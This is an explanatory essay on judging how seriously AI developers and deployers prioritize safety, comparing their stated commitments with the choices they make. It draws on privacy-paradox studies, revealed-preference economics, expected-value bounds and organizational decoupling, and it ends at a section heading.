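# Stated and revealed commitment to safety in organizations that develop and deploy AI

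## The privacy paradox and the question it raises about AI companies

Organizations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) commonly say that safety is a priority, meaning that they take care to keep their systems from causing harm and would make some sacrifices to do so. Regulators, customers, investors and prospective employees all have reasons to want to know how far this is true. Few of them can sit in on the meetings where an organization would have to act on that priority, so they judge by what the organization says and what they can see of its conduct.

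Stated commitment is what an organization says about the weight it gives to safety or what it will do for safety, whether in a press release, a policy document, an executive's testimony or any other channel. Revealed priority is the weight on safety that an observer can infer from choices in which safety competed with something else the organization wanted, such as an earlier release or lower costs. A company therefore reveals very little by running a test that costs nothing and delays nothing. Both terms apply to developers, which train AI models, and to deployers, which use AI models, usually built by others, in their own products or decisions. For example, a laboratory that trains the model behind a chatbot is a developer, and a hospital that uses such a model to sort patients by urgency is a deployer.

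It is hard to judge a company's commitment to safety when its statements and conduct conflict. Suppose a developer announces that safety comes first and, some months later, cuts the testing of a new model from six weeks to two because a competitor is about to release. The announcement may have been insincere. But the company may have had good grounds to think the last four weeks of tests redundant, or it may have used "safety" to mean something those tests did not measure. An outsider who rejects every such explanation will condemn some careful companies, but accepting every one would make careless companies impossible to detect.

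Privacy researchers have studied a similar inference for over twenty years. People say they care about their personal data, then hand it over for a small discount. This reported mismatch is called the privacy paradox, and researchers debating what it proves have found many ways to get the inference wrong.

### How researchers found the paradox

*E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt, 2001) reports an early experiment, held in December 2000 at Humboldt University in Berlin. The researchers recruited 206 volunteers, nearly all students, to shop online for a compact camera or a winter jacket. Participants would spend their own money, with a one-in-ten chance of a 60 percent discount. They first completed a privacy questionnaire and signed a privacy statement. One version set out their rights under European law, while a harsher one warned that their data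 would go to an anonymous entity for unknown uses. An animated shopping assistant called Luci then offered them 56 questions, each with a "no answer" button. Sales staff from a Berlin shop helped write the questions, and the researchers deliberately included some that no shop needed answered, such as how photogenic or conceited the customer was.

The 171 participants in the final analysis answered about 86 percent of the questions on average. The researchers labelled 30 percent of the sample "privacy fundamentalists", and this group's answer rate was only ten percentage points lower than that of the least concerned group. The wording of the privacy statement had no detectable effect on how much people told Luci.

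In a less quoted result of the same experiment, participants' behavior was closer to their stated concern. Before the questions began, the page invited participants to enter their home address without giving a reason. Of the 42 least concerned participants, 27 entered it, compared with 13 of the 50 fundamentalists. Concern therefore predicted behavior rather well when the request was plainly about identity and did not help with the shopping, but much less well in a sales conversation where answers were used to recommend a product.

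*Privacy and Rationality in Individual Decision Making* (Acquisti and Grossklags, 2005) reports on an anonymous online survey that asked people about both their attitudes and their past behavior. The survey, conducted in May 2004, offered a flat $16 for completion and drew 119 responses. About 89 percent of respondents reported moderate or high concern about privacy. Yet among those with high concern about giving out offline identifying details such as name and address, 87.5 percent had signed up for a supermarket loyalty card under their real details. Of the respondents who worried particularly about credit card fraud and identity theft, only 25.9 percent used credit alerts.

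These percentages come from small groups, with fewer than fifty people behind the loyalty-card figure, and they rely on what respondents remembered and chose to report about their behavior. Acquisti and Grossklags also found that at least three quarters of the sample had taken some step to protect their privacy, such as breaking off a purchase or entering false information in a form. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) describes nearly 90 percent of respondents as "highly concerned", but the original survey found high concern in 54 percent and medium concern in 36 percent.

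According to Solove's *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), the mismatch became known as the "privacy paradox" after Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne used the phrase in the title of a 2007 article that compared what people intended to disclose with what they did disclose. The phrase is older than that article, and Kokolakis's *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (2017) also credits it to a 2001 work by Brown.

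Most of these studies left open the possibility that people gave up data because protecting it was a nuisance. Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2010), in *Unwillingness to pay for privacy*, designed an experiment to rule out that explanation. They gave 225 students in Berlin the chance to buy one DVD, with a subsidy of seven euros, from either of two branches of the same retailer. The order forms lay side by side. Both branches asked for name, postal address and email address. One also required date of birth and monthly income, and the other year of birth and favorite color. When the more intrusive branch was one euro cheaper, 39 of 42 buyers chose it. When prices were equal, 15 buyers chose the more intrusive branch and 17 chose the other. In a questionnaire afterwards, 95 percent of participants said they were interested in protecting their personal information, and 75 percent said their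 interest was very strong.

The equal-price result is harder to explain away, because buyers could have kept their income private at no extra cost. All 13 customers of the intrusive branch who gave a clear answer were dissatisfied with its privacy practices. But there were only 32 buyers, and their 17 to 15 split is compatible with anything from about 36 to 69 percent of such buyers preferring the more private branch. The comparison also leaves out the 151 participants who bought nothing. Fewer than 9 percent of them gave privacy or lack of trust as their main reason, but that could still be as many as 13 people who protected their data by not buying.

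The same pattern appears with newer technology. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. They found that 82 percent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, while 47 percent had discussed their health with it and 35 percent their finances. These answers may not conflict, since someone who has told a chatbot about an illness has good reason to call the conversation sensitive.

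### How large the gap is

The word "paradox" covers two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that many people who say they are concerned about privacy still disclose a great deal, and the experiments support this well enough. The second is that people with more concern disclose no less than people with little. This is a claim about correlation, and the evidence goes against it.

Two groups of researchers have pooled the published studies, and both found a weak but nonzero link between privacy concern and information sharing. Baruh and colleagues (2017) found a correlation of −.13 and Yu and colleagues (2020) found −.06, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 means that concern and sharing move in perfect opposition. If concern and sharing each follow a bell curve, someone in the more concerned half of a population has about a 54 percent chance of being in the less-sharing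 half on the earlier figure and 52 percent on the later one, compared with 50 percent if there were no link. A weak link is roughly what research on attitudes would predict, since psychologists have long known that attitudes in general predict behavior only partly, a pattern called the attitude-behavior gap.

Yu and colleagues nevertheless announced that their analysis confirmed the paradox. Dienlin and Sun (2021) challenged that conclusion in a published comment, *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, and their central objection applies well beyond privacy. Yu and colleagues had hypothesized that concern has no significant effect on disclosure, and then treated a non-significant result as proof. A result is non-significant when chance alone could easily have produced data like those observed. This can happen because there is no link, or because there is one but the study was too small or too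 noisy to detect it. The studies that Baruh and colleagues pooled had a median sample of 300 people. A study of that size will miss a true correlation of −.13 about four times in ten, and one of −.06 about four times in five. We should therefore expect many null results even if people do act on their concerns a little.

Yu and colleagues also tested the wrong effect. Their statistical model followed a theory in which concern shapes intentions and intentions shape behavior, but they looked only at the influence of concern on behavior that remained after controlling for intentions. Dienlin and Sun point out that the total relation is the plain correlation, which in the same paper is −.063 and statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval from −.120 to −.005). Perceived risk, which is closely related to concern, had a stronger link to disclosure, at −.165. Some of the reported measures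 of model fit were also wrong.

To show that there is no link, researchers have to say in advance how small a correlation is too small to matter, and then check whether the whole confidence interval falls inside that range. Dienlin and Sun set the limit at .05 in either direction. The interval from Baruh and colleagues, −.18 to −.07, lies entirely outside it and counts against the paradox. The interval from Yu and colleagues crosses the limit, so it is inconclusive. Dienlin and Sun also computed a Bayes factor, the ratio of how probable the data are under one hypothesis to how probable they are under another. They found the data from Yu and colleagues about four times as probable if there is a small negative correlation as if there is none. The limit of .05 is a choice, and Dienlin discloses having found mostly against the paradox in earlier work, but neither fact changes the need to set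 a limit in advance and compare the whole interval with it.

The same mistake is easy to make with companies. An analyst might score twelve AI developers on the strength of their safety statements and the length of their testing before release, find no significant association, and conclude that the statements are empty. But with twelve cases, a correlation has to exceed about .58 to be significant, which is several times larger than any correlation found among people. The analyst would also be comparing different companies at a single time, which can't show whether a particular company tests more after it makes a stronger commitment. Finding that out requires following the company over the years.

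### Three readings of the same behavior

Solove, a legal scholar, sorts responses to the privacy paradox into two camps and rejects the premise they share. Both camps' positions and his own have counterparts in arguments about AI companies.

The behavior valuation argument, as Solove calls it, holds that people's conduct is a better measure of what they value than what they say. It rests on revealed preference, the economists' method of inferring what an actor values from its choices among available alternatives. The law professor James Cooper, for instance, holds that surveys establish only that privacy has some value, and that policymakers can learn what they need to know from the trade-offs people make. Proponents usually go on to argue for lighter privacy regulation. Applied to the developer that cut its testing, the argument is that the company has shown it values a competitive lead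 more than four weeks of tests, and that its announcement was publicity. This argument has some force, because the choice had consequences for the company and the announcement may have had none.

Beresford and colleagues wrote that their experiment demonstrates an unwillingness to pay for privacy. Solove replies that it demonstrates only an unwillingness to pay one euro to hide one's income from a shop, in a country where European law restricts what the shop may do with the information. The students may have valued privacy a good deal but seen little risk in this disclosure. Similarly, the shortened test is evidence of how much the company valued those four weeks for that model, given what it believed about the danger. It is evidence of how much the company values safety in general only if we add premises about what the company knew and what else it could have done.

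The behavior distortion argument holds that people have real preferences for privacy, but that bias, ignorance, manipulative design and inconvenience lead them to make choices that don't reflect those preferences. Even the price people put on their data depends on how a researcher asks. Acquisti and Grossklags give an example of ignorance. When they asked who besides the buyer and the merchant would hold data on an online credit card purchase, 34.5 percent of respondents answered "nobody", forgetting the bank.

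It has proved hard to establish which distortion drives disclosure. Cofone tried to separate temptation from uncertainty in an experiment with 357 participants. They could take a $7 coffee voucher and have their name and favorite drink published on a website, take a $5 voucher and stay private, or wait a week for more information before choosing. Someone who fears giving in to temptation should pay to lock in the private option early, and someone unsure of the risk should pay to wait. When waiting cost a dollar, 14 percent waited, and when deciding early cost a dollar, 10 percent took the private voucher early. With about 120 people in each group, that difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Cofone gives more weight to how the share who waited changed. It was 22 percent with no penalty, rose to 61 percent when deciding early cost a dollar, and fell only to 14 percent when waiting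 did. Cofone concludes that uncertainty drives disclosure more than temptation does. That may be right, but the group in which 61 percent waited also got a dollar more for waiting than for deciding early, and a share that starts at 22 percent has little room to fall.

Applied to an AI company, the distortion argument is that the company's leaders do want safety but rivals, investors and deadlines push them off course. The argument only partly carries over from privacy. A company can misjudge a risk because the science is immature, much as a shopper misjudges what a store will do with a birth date. But competitive pressure is one of the things the company weighed against safety, and revealed priority is supposed to measure how much safety an organization gives up under pressure. Calling the pressure a distortion replaces the choice the company made with the one it would have made if safety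 required no sacrifice. The argument is stronger as a claim about what to change. If every developer would test longer provided its rivals did too, a rule that binds all of them would change their conduct without changing anyone's values.

Solove argues that there is no paradox. People express a general view when they say in a survey that they value privacy, but when they give a retailer an address, they judge the risk of one disclosure to one recipient at one moment. They can be sincere in both cases. Solove cites a study by Zeynep Tufekci of social media profiles in which the odds of a man listing a phone number were three times those of a woman, while participants freely listed their politics and religion. They seem to have been guarding against a harm they could picture, unwanted contact. Solove adds that people may want little privacy for themselves and still value the right to it, for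 others and for society. Psychologists would recognize part of this argument as the compatibility principle, which holds that an attitude predicts a behavior well only when both concern the same action, target, context and time.

Applied to AI companies, the claim is that a general statement about safety and a particular release decision may concern different things. If a developer's leaders use "safety" to mean preventing the use of its models to build weapons, the developer does not contradict itself by releasing a chatbot that gives even very poor medical advice. Critics who treat "safety" as a single thing and every lapse as proof of hypocrisy make the generalization that Solove objects to.

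Defenders of this reading should acknowledge that if no particular decision can conflict with a general commitment, no decision can support it either, and the commitment doesn't help an outsider predict the next decision. Solove's account also doesn't easily explain the equal-price DVD sales, where about half of buyers made a disclosure they disliked even though avoiding it would have cost them nothing.

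The three positions lead to different predictions about what happens when circumstances change. If a company's conduct reflects how little it values safety, more time and better information should make little difference. If pressure or ignorance distorts the conduct, relieving them should change it. If the statement and the conduct were about different things, a statement that names the specific conduct should match it much more closely. A single shortened test cannot show which position is right about a given company.

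### Where persons and companies differ

All of this evidence comes from individuals, not firms, so applying its lessons to AI companies is an argument by analogy. Some of those lessons are matters of logic and should hold for any actor: a null result in a small sample proves little, and one act under one set of conditions does not establish a general value. But the psychological findings, such as that hurried shoppers neglect distant harms, are not evidence that a board of directors does the same.

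The analogy is weakest when it compares what survey respondents and companies say. The people who answered Acquisti and Grossklags were anonymous and received $16 whatever they said. They may have wanted to look thoughtful, and their answers may contain survey artifacts (patterns caused by the questions, the setting or who replies), but they had next to nothing to gain by exaggerating. A company that talks about safety is usually trying to persuade someone, and what it says may be part of why customers buy, regulators hold off, researchers join and investors put in money. An outsider therefore has to allow for motive as well as vagueness. But having an audience can also discourage exaggeration, since employees, courts and journalists may hold a company to its words, whereas nobody holds a survey respondent to an answer on a five-point scale.

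A company also does not have a single mind, as a person does. One department may write the public statement while another sets the release date, and both may be sincere. A mismatch between a company's words and its conduct is therefore weaker evidence of lying than it would be in an individual. The mismatch is still not excusable, because the company's leaders are responsible for making the two consistent.

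A company also has less excuse than a shopper. Solove argues that individuals cannot realistically manage their own privacy, because thousands of organizations combine and analyze their data in ways nobody could follow. A large AI developer can hire people to study its models, decide how much time they get, and read their findings before anyone outside does. Some risks will remain uncertain, but the developer's decisions affect how uncertain they are.

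The harm also falls on different people. Someone who trades a home address for a discount mostly risks their own privacy, whereas a developer that skips a test, or a hospital that installs a triage model without checking it, endangers other people. This matters for the behavior valuation camp's policy conclusion, because even if a company's conduct proved that it places little value on safety, it would not follow that regulators should defer to that valuation, as they might to a shopper's indifference about favorite colors.

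## What a company's choices can reveal about its priorities

For an outsider judging how much weight a company gives to safety, the most useful quantity to estimate is the rate at which the company trades speed, revenue or market share for reductions in risk. A developer that will spend $10 million to lower the chance of some accident by one percentage point, but won't spend $20 million, has a rate between $10 million and $20 million per percentage point. The rate applies to the next reduction in risk, and it can change as a company does more. If the first week of tests finds the worst faults, each later week reduces risk by less, so a company that already tests thoroughly may reasonably turn down a test that a careless rival ought to run.

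### How economists read preferences from choices

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. Economists at the time explained purchases by the utility, or satisfaction, that people got from goods, but many thought utility was impossible to measure. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), Samuelson wanted to do without utility and work only from observable choices.

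In *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) set out the basic rule that a buyer who picks one basket of goods when another cost no more reveals a preference for the basket picked. Samuelson's weak axiom adds that a buyer who has revealed a preference for one basket over another should not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion.

Suppose a developer has ten engineer-weeks to divide between safety tests and new features, each of which takes one week. It runs six tests and builds four features. Three tests and six features would have taken only nine weeks, so the developer has revealed a preference for the first mix over the second. The next quarter, it runs three tests and builds six features. This is consistent with its earlier choice if a test now takes two weeks, a feature still takes one, and the developer has twelve weeks in all,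 because the earlier mix would have taken sixteen. But if a test still takes one week, a feature takes two, and the developer has fifteen weeks, it could have repeated the earlier mix in fourteen. Its new choice then violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. An outsider who knew only that the number of tests had halved could not tell these two cases apart.

In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule to exclude longer cycles, in which a buyer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to check whether a finite list of choices is consistent with pursuing a single stable goal. A company can pass this check without having a good goal. For example, a developer that always released its systems as early as possible would pass. Almost any company would also pass if only two or three of its decisions were on record.

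The analyst also has to decide which choices to study together. An analyst who looks only at tests and release dates assumes that how much testing the company would give up for an earlier release does not depend on anything else it does. Economists call this assumption weak separability, and Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out that every empirical study of consumption relies on it, openly or not. The assumption will often be false for AI developers. A company that can monitor how customers use a model and withdraw it within the hour needs less advance testing than one that publishes a model for anyone to download and can never recall it. If a developer cuts testing while expanding its monitoring, an analyst who counts only weeks of testing will conclude that safety has become a lower priority when it may not have.

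### Values multiplied by beliefs

Models of consumer choice usually leave out beliefs because, as Beck notes, they assume that buyers know everything relevant about the goods. When that assumption fails, inferring preferences from choices becomes unreliable. In one of Beck's examples, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi would make poor predictions about what Sam will choose to eat. AI developers also often choose with incomplete information, since nobody knows precisely how much a month of testing lowers the risk from a new model.

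Treat the company for now as a single decision-maker that is considering a delay. Let C be what the delay would cost it. Let Δp be the amount by which the company believes the delay would lower the probability of some harm, and let L be the financial loss that the company would regard as just as bad as that harm. A company that weighs costs against expected benefits will delay when

Δp × L > C

and release on time otherwise. Even if an outsider knows C exactly, the decision shows only whether the product of Δp and L is larger or smaller than C. It gives no information about the size of either factor alone.

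Suppose the company accepts a delay that costs $100 million. If it thinks the delay cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or one chance in a thousand, it must value avoiding the loss at $100 billion or more. If it thinks the delay cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points, that figure rises to $1 trillion or more. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the company's belief about how much the delay cuts the risk, which an outsider cannot see.

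A refusal to delay is just as ambiguous. One company might value preventing the harm at $50 billion and believe that a delay would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, while another values preventing it at $5 trillion and believes the cut would be 0.001 percentage points. Both expect a benefit of $50 million from a delay that costs $100 million, so both release on time, although the second cares a hundred times as much about the harm. If a convincing study then found that a delay would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the second company would expect a benefit of $5 billion and would delay, while the first would still release on time. A company's response to bad news about risk can therefore reveal more about its priorities than its earlier conduct. An internal risk estimate written before the decision would also help, because it is direct evidence of what the company believed.

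Some choices reveal a company's beliefs but not its values. If a company chooses between two equally expensive safeguards against the same harm, the loss it assigns to that harm, L, is the same for both and cancels out. The choice shows only which safeguard the company thinks works better.

C is also harder to estimate than it looks. If a delay lets engineers fix faults that would have cost $70 million in refunds, its net cost is $30 million rather than $100 million, and the lower bound on L falls from $100 billion to $30 billion. Good publicity from a delay also reduces its net cost. A delay required by law reveals nothing about the company's priorities, because the company had no choice. Similarly, a small developer with cash for only two more months did not reject a six-month delay, because that option was unavailable and the weak axiom covers only available options. Outsiders can usually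 see which option a company chose but have to guess what the others were.

L combines what the harm would cost the company, in lawsuits and lost customers, with the weight its leaders put on harm to other people. People asking about commitment to safety usually want to know about the second, and arithmetic can sometimes help separate the two. A company worth $200 billion that cared only about its owners would set L no higher than $200 billion, since the owners cannot lose more than that. It would pay $100 million for the delay only if it thought the delay cut the risk by at least 0.05 percentage points. If the company estimated in its own documents that the cut was 0.01 percentage points and delayed anyway, then it gave weight to other people's losses or expected some further benefit from waiting.

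Beliefs about competitors widen the range further. A developer may think that if it holds a model back, rivals will sell something equally dangerous to the same customers. If rivals would restore half of the risk that the delay removes, the delay achieves half as much and L has to be twice as large to justify it. These are the smallest values of L at which a $100 million delay would be worthwhile:

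| Believed cut in risk before rivals respond | Rivals restore none of it | Rivals restore half | Rivals restore nine tenths | Rivals restore all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $100 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion | no amount is enough |
| 0.01 percentage points | $1 trillion | $2 trillion | $10 trillion | no amount is enough |

In the last column, a company that dreads the harm behaves exactly like one that is indifferent to it. If the company thinks its rivals are more careless than it is, concern about the harm even becomes a reason to release sooner. The belief that rivals would fill the gap may be sincere, but it is also convenient, because it excuses any release the company wanted to make for commercial reasons. An outsider can test the belief by checking whether rivals did fill the gap when a company held back in the past. An outsider can also ask whether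 the company would support an enforceable rule that bound its rivals as well. Such a rule would remove the excuse, so a company with a high L should want the delay.

Because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that economists should abandon revealed preference. In his view, its defenders mistook a fair concern about testing theories for a ban on mentioning beliefs and other mental states. Defenders answer that choices are the main evidence economists have, and that it is safer to treat a preference as nothing more than a pattern in those choices. On that view, an outsider could call speed a developer's priority because the developer keeps choosing it, without considering its beliefs.

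Beck rejects this for reasons that apply directly to companies. If a priority is only a pattern of choices, then saying that a company released early because it puts speed first only restates that it releases early, without explaining why. The pattern may also fail to predict the next choice once beliefs change, as it did with Sam. This second objection matters more for AI, where the models and their risks change quickly and outsiders mostly want to know what a company will do in a new situation. Hausman's remedy seems to go too far, though, because a choice combined with good evidence about beliefs and alternatives can still put a bound on L, as in the examples above.

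### Privacy experiments in which the measured value moved

People's choices can imply very different values depending on which option they already have, even when their beliefs stay the same. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) reports an experiment in which women at a Pittsburgh shopping mall received a prepaid card for completing a survey. The card was either an anonymous one worth $10 or an identified one worth $12, which let the researchers link purchases to the shopper's name. Shoppers given the anonymous card could swap it for the identified one, in effect selling their privacy for $2, while those given the identified card could make the opposite swap, in effect buying privacy for $2. Both groups chose between the same two cards, so if the starting card made no difference, the same proportion of each group should have ended up with the anonymous card. But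 52.1 percent of the first group kept the anonymous card, and only 9.7 percent of the second group switched to it.

In economics, willingness to accept is the lowest payment for which someone would give a thing up, and willingness to pay is the most they would pay to get it. Acquisti and colleagues estimated that willingness to accept was 5.47 times willingness to pay in their experiment, compared with an average of 2.92 times for ordinary goods. The estimate is rough because it assumes that everyone who ended up with the anonymous card valued anonymity at exactly $2 and everyone else valued it at nothing, and because only six of the 62 women in the second group made the swap. The evidence that the order of the options affected choices is weaker. Among shoppers who started with no card and chose from a printed sheet, 42.2 percent took the anonymous card when it was listed first and 26.7 percent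 when it was listed second. Chance would produce a difference that large about 6 percent of the time.

In a company, the counterpart is the difference between keeping an old safeguard and adding a new one. Suppose one developer tests for six weeks and another for two, the extra four weeks would cost each the same amount, and neither changes its schedule. Both may simply prefer what they are used to, but an analyst might conclude that the first values the extra weeks more than the money and the second values them less. Companies also have reasons to keep their current schedules that the shoppers lacked. The shoppers only had to drop one card in a bin and take another, whereas a company has to hire and train testers, and journalists are more likely to notice when a company drops a safeguard than when it never had one. It would be fairer to compare companies that face the same decision from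 the same starting point.

The gap can be even wider when people only name a price. Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, surveyed 2,416 Americans and found that the median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep certain data private but would demand $80 to give access to it. Respondents wanted significantly more when a prompt mentioned health data than when it mentioned demographic data. Some of the people who named high prices may have been objecting to the question. Acquisti and colleagues quote the marketing professor Shane Frederick's suggestion that sellers name high values to signal that their dignity is not for sale. Winegar and Sunstein advise policymakers to give little or no attention to either figure unless people first get help with their biases and the gaps in their information.

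Companies produce stated figures of this kind when they tell a regulator what a rule would be worth or cost. A firm might insist that a proposed audit is not worth $5 million a year, yet refuse $80 million a year to give up a similar audit it already has. Its answer might also change if the regulator described the audit as protection against a particular kind of attack rather than against "misuse" in general. Neither figure should be used as L in the formula.

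Convenience also affects choices. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) studied students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology choosing a digital wallet for bitcoin. The researchers randomized the order in which the wallets appeared, and this clearly affected which one students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. More information about privacy did not reduce the mismatch. The World Economic Forum's *Would you give up your friend's privacy for pizza?*, a popular account of the study, adds that about half of the students began an extra step to encrypt their information, and only half of those finished it.

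A company's release process also has defaults. If a model goes out on the planned date unless someone objects, an overworked safety team will probably stop fewer releases than if every release needed its signature. The people and their values could be identical under both rules. Similarly, an engineer may open an incident report, find it too long and abandon it, much like the unfinished encryption step. But unlike the students, a company can choose its defaults. A single release under a bad default is weak evidence about the company's priorities, but keeping that default after it has caused trouble is much better evidence.

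In the best-known part of the study, the researchers offered some students a free pizza for the email addresses of three friends. This is closer to an AI company's position than most privacy experiments are, because the students were giving away other people's privacy. The World Economic Forum's account reports that an overwhelming majority chose pizza over protecting their friends, but omits that nearly all the students who got no such offer also handed over the addresses. The pizza did sharply reduce the share who protected their friends, but that share was already small. Similarly, blaming a developer's limited testing on competition requires comparing it with how much the developer tested when no rival was close.

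Outcomes don't always reflect a decision. *Designing Consent*, a field experiment that randomized the cookie banners on websites, found that many users dismissed the banner without making an explicit choice, so the default applied. When an option took extra clicks, some users chose one that was easier to reach. Similarly, a company's test may lapse because the engineer who ran it moved to another team. The lapse is evidence of how well the company maintains its safeguards, which is part of priority in a broad sense, but it is not evidence that anyone weighed the test against its cost and rejected it.

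Cofone's voucher experiment shows how much timing can affect a choice. Every group could get the same extra $2 for giving up some privacy. When timing did not affect the value of the vouchers, 53 percent immediately agreed to let the website publish their details. That share was 65 percent when waiting cost a dollar and 29 percent when deciding early cost a dollar. Anyone who counted only immediate disclosures would have concluded that the groups valued privacy very differently. Similarly, a developer may release a system in March because its financial quarter ends then, and the date may reflect little about how it generally weighs money against harm.

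Cofone attributes such behavior to structural uncertainty, which means that people do not know enough about the processes that determine their risk. If a future payoff V has a known, constant rate λ of vanishing, its expected value after a wait of T years is e^(−λT) × V, and each further year of waiting reduces that value by the same proportion. If λ is unknown, the first year of waiting reduces the expected value by a larger proportion than later years do, so a consistent decision-maker can look impatient.

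Suppose a developer can earn $100 million by releasing a model now or $150 million by releasing a better-tested version in a year, unless a rival takes the market first. The developer thinks the rival is equally likely to be slow (arriving at a rate of λ = 0.1 a year) or fast (λ = 1 a year). The chance that the market will still be open in a year is then about 64 percent, so waiting is worth about $95 million and the developer releases now. But if the choice is between $100 million in two years and $150 million in three, the expected values are about $48 million and $59 million, so the developer plans to wait the extra year. To an outsider, the developer looks like a company that always promises more testing for a later model.

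The developer's behavior after two years can show whether its promise was serious. If the market is still open by then, the threat is probably slow, so the developer should now value the extra year at well over $100 million and keep to its plan. If it drops the plan without fresh news of a rival, it looks more like it is giving in to temptation.

### Whose preference is it?

The formula treats a company as a single decision-maker with one L and one Δp. Economists used to make the same simplification about households, but Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that household spending frequently fails tests that a single consistent buyer would pass. Economists responded with models in which household members have separate preferences and bargain over what to buy. If one member gains bargaining power, the household's purchases can change even though no member's preferences have. A company's conduct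 could change in the same way when a new investor joins the board or a respected head of safety leaves.

A group can make circular choices even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose a developer's executives rank a full release first, a limited release second and a delay third. The board ranks a limited release first, a delay second and a full release third. The safety staff most want a delay, but they prefer a full release to a limited one because they think a limited release would help attackers before defenders could study the model. If each group has one vote, full release beats limited release, limited release beats delay, and delay beats full release. Few companies decide by such votes, but different people may take part each time a pair of options comes up, and the record will then contain contradictions that no individual holds.

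Sociologists have a broader account of how an organization's work can differ from what it says. In their 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many formal structures, such as offices, plans and review procedures, because the people they depend on expect to see them. Because these structures may not suit the daily work, organizations keep the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. To do this, organizations avoid close inspection, and people inside and outside assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

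A company can fail to act on its stated commitment to safety without anyone lying. Suppose a board approves a rule that every model must have a safety review before release. The chief executive promises investors a spring launch, assuming the review will take two weeks, as it did last time. The product team runs late and gives the reviewers the model four days before launch. The reviewers truthfully report that the tests they ran found no serious problem, and investors hear that the review is complete, but the review has lost most of its value. An outsider could fairly conclude that safety had low priority in this organization's decisions, because nobody who knew about the four days was both able and willing to delay the launch. It would be unfair to conclude that the board never meant what it approved.

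Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell's 2012 review, *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but does not carry it out, as with the four-day review. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the policy faithfully, but the policy has little to do with the intended result. For example, a developer might spend heavily on testing whether a model refuses rude requests when the serious danger is what the model can do unsupervised. Bromley and Powell argued that means-ends decoupling was becoming more common as outside pressure pushed organizations to carry out their policies and document that they had.

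Means-ends decoupling is the harder of the two to detect from a company's choices. The company spends real money, so C is large, and it may sincerely believe that Δp is large too. By the formula, it gives safety high priority, even though the actual reduction in risk is close to zero. Better evidence comes from what its leaders do after someone shows them that the tests miss the danger. If they keep paying for the same tests and change nothing else, they probably want something other than safety, such as the approval of people who like to see tests.

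## Sorting safety statements by how specific and how costly they are

Before comparing a company's choices with its statements, an outside analyst needs to work out what the statements commit the company to. Some statements, such as a promise to develop AI "responsibly", are compatible with almost any release date or testing budget, so no later choice could clearly break them. Others name a test, a deadline and a person in charge. The analyst therefore needs to know how precisely each statement describes future conduct and what the company would lose by acting differently.

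### Collecting and coding the statements

The analyst should choose a period and a list of channels before reading anything, because someone who starts from memorable quotations will tend to find the ones that fit an existing opinion. For a developer, the list would include:

- mission text
- executives' interviews and testimony
- pledges to governments
- the documentation published with each model
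- securities filings
- the safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models

Companies revise these documents, so the analyst should save a dated copy of each.

The next step is to separate promises from expressions of value and claims of fact. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a claim of fact when he told the US Congress that the benefits of the company's tools so far "vastly outweigh the risks" (quoted in De, Lima and Zou, *What is Safety?*, 2026). This statement doesn't commit OpenAI to anything. Model documentation mostly records what a company did once. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described an open-ended search for unknown hazards in 2022, but that doesn't show it still conducts such searches.

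The coder then assigns each promise six codes. The actor is whoever must act, and the action is what an observer with full access would see if the company kept the promise. The threshold is the condition that triggers the duty, and the date is a deadline or a frequency. An escape clause is any wording that lets the company do nothing without breaking the promise. The penalty is what the company would lose by breaking it. Few promises mention a penalty, so the coder has to look for one in laws, contracts and the likely reaction of customers and staff.

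*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes many sentences that readers can practice sorting. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that "safety cases and mitigations may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, promised internal reports on its capability tests "at least once every six months".

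| Code | Google DeepMind | G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Nobody named | The company |
| Action | Update safety cases and mitigations, in ways left open | Report detailed test results to its AI governance board and executive committee |
| Threshold | Whenever an update seems necessary to an unnamed judge | None, since the duty always applies |
| Date | None | At least every six months |
| Escape clause | "may" and "if deemed necessary" | None |
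| Penalty | None stated | None stated |

Google DeepMind's previous version would have rated better, because in it the company wrote that the safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its faults) and revised threat models. G42's promise is easier to check than either, at least for someone inside the company. But the reports are internal and producing two a year takes few resources, so the precise wording is weak evidence that G42 gives safety much weight.

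Two people should code the same sentences without seeing each other's answers. If each labels 70 percent of the sentences vague, they will agree on 58 percent by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Suppose they agree on 80 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved. Here it is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. A figure that low would suggest that the coding instructions need work.

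### Cheap talk and costly signals

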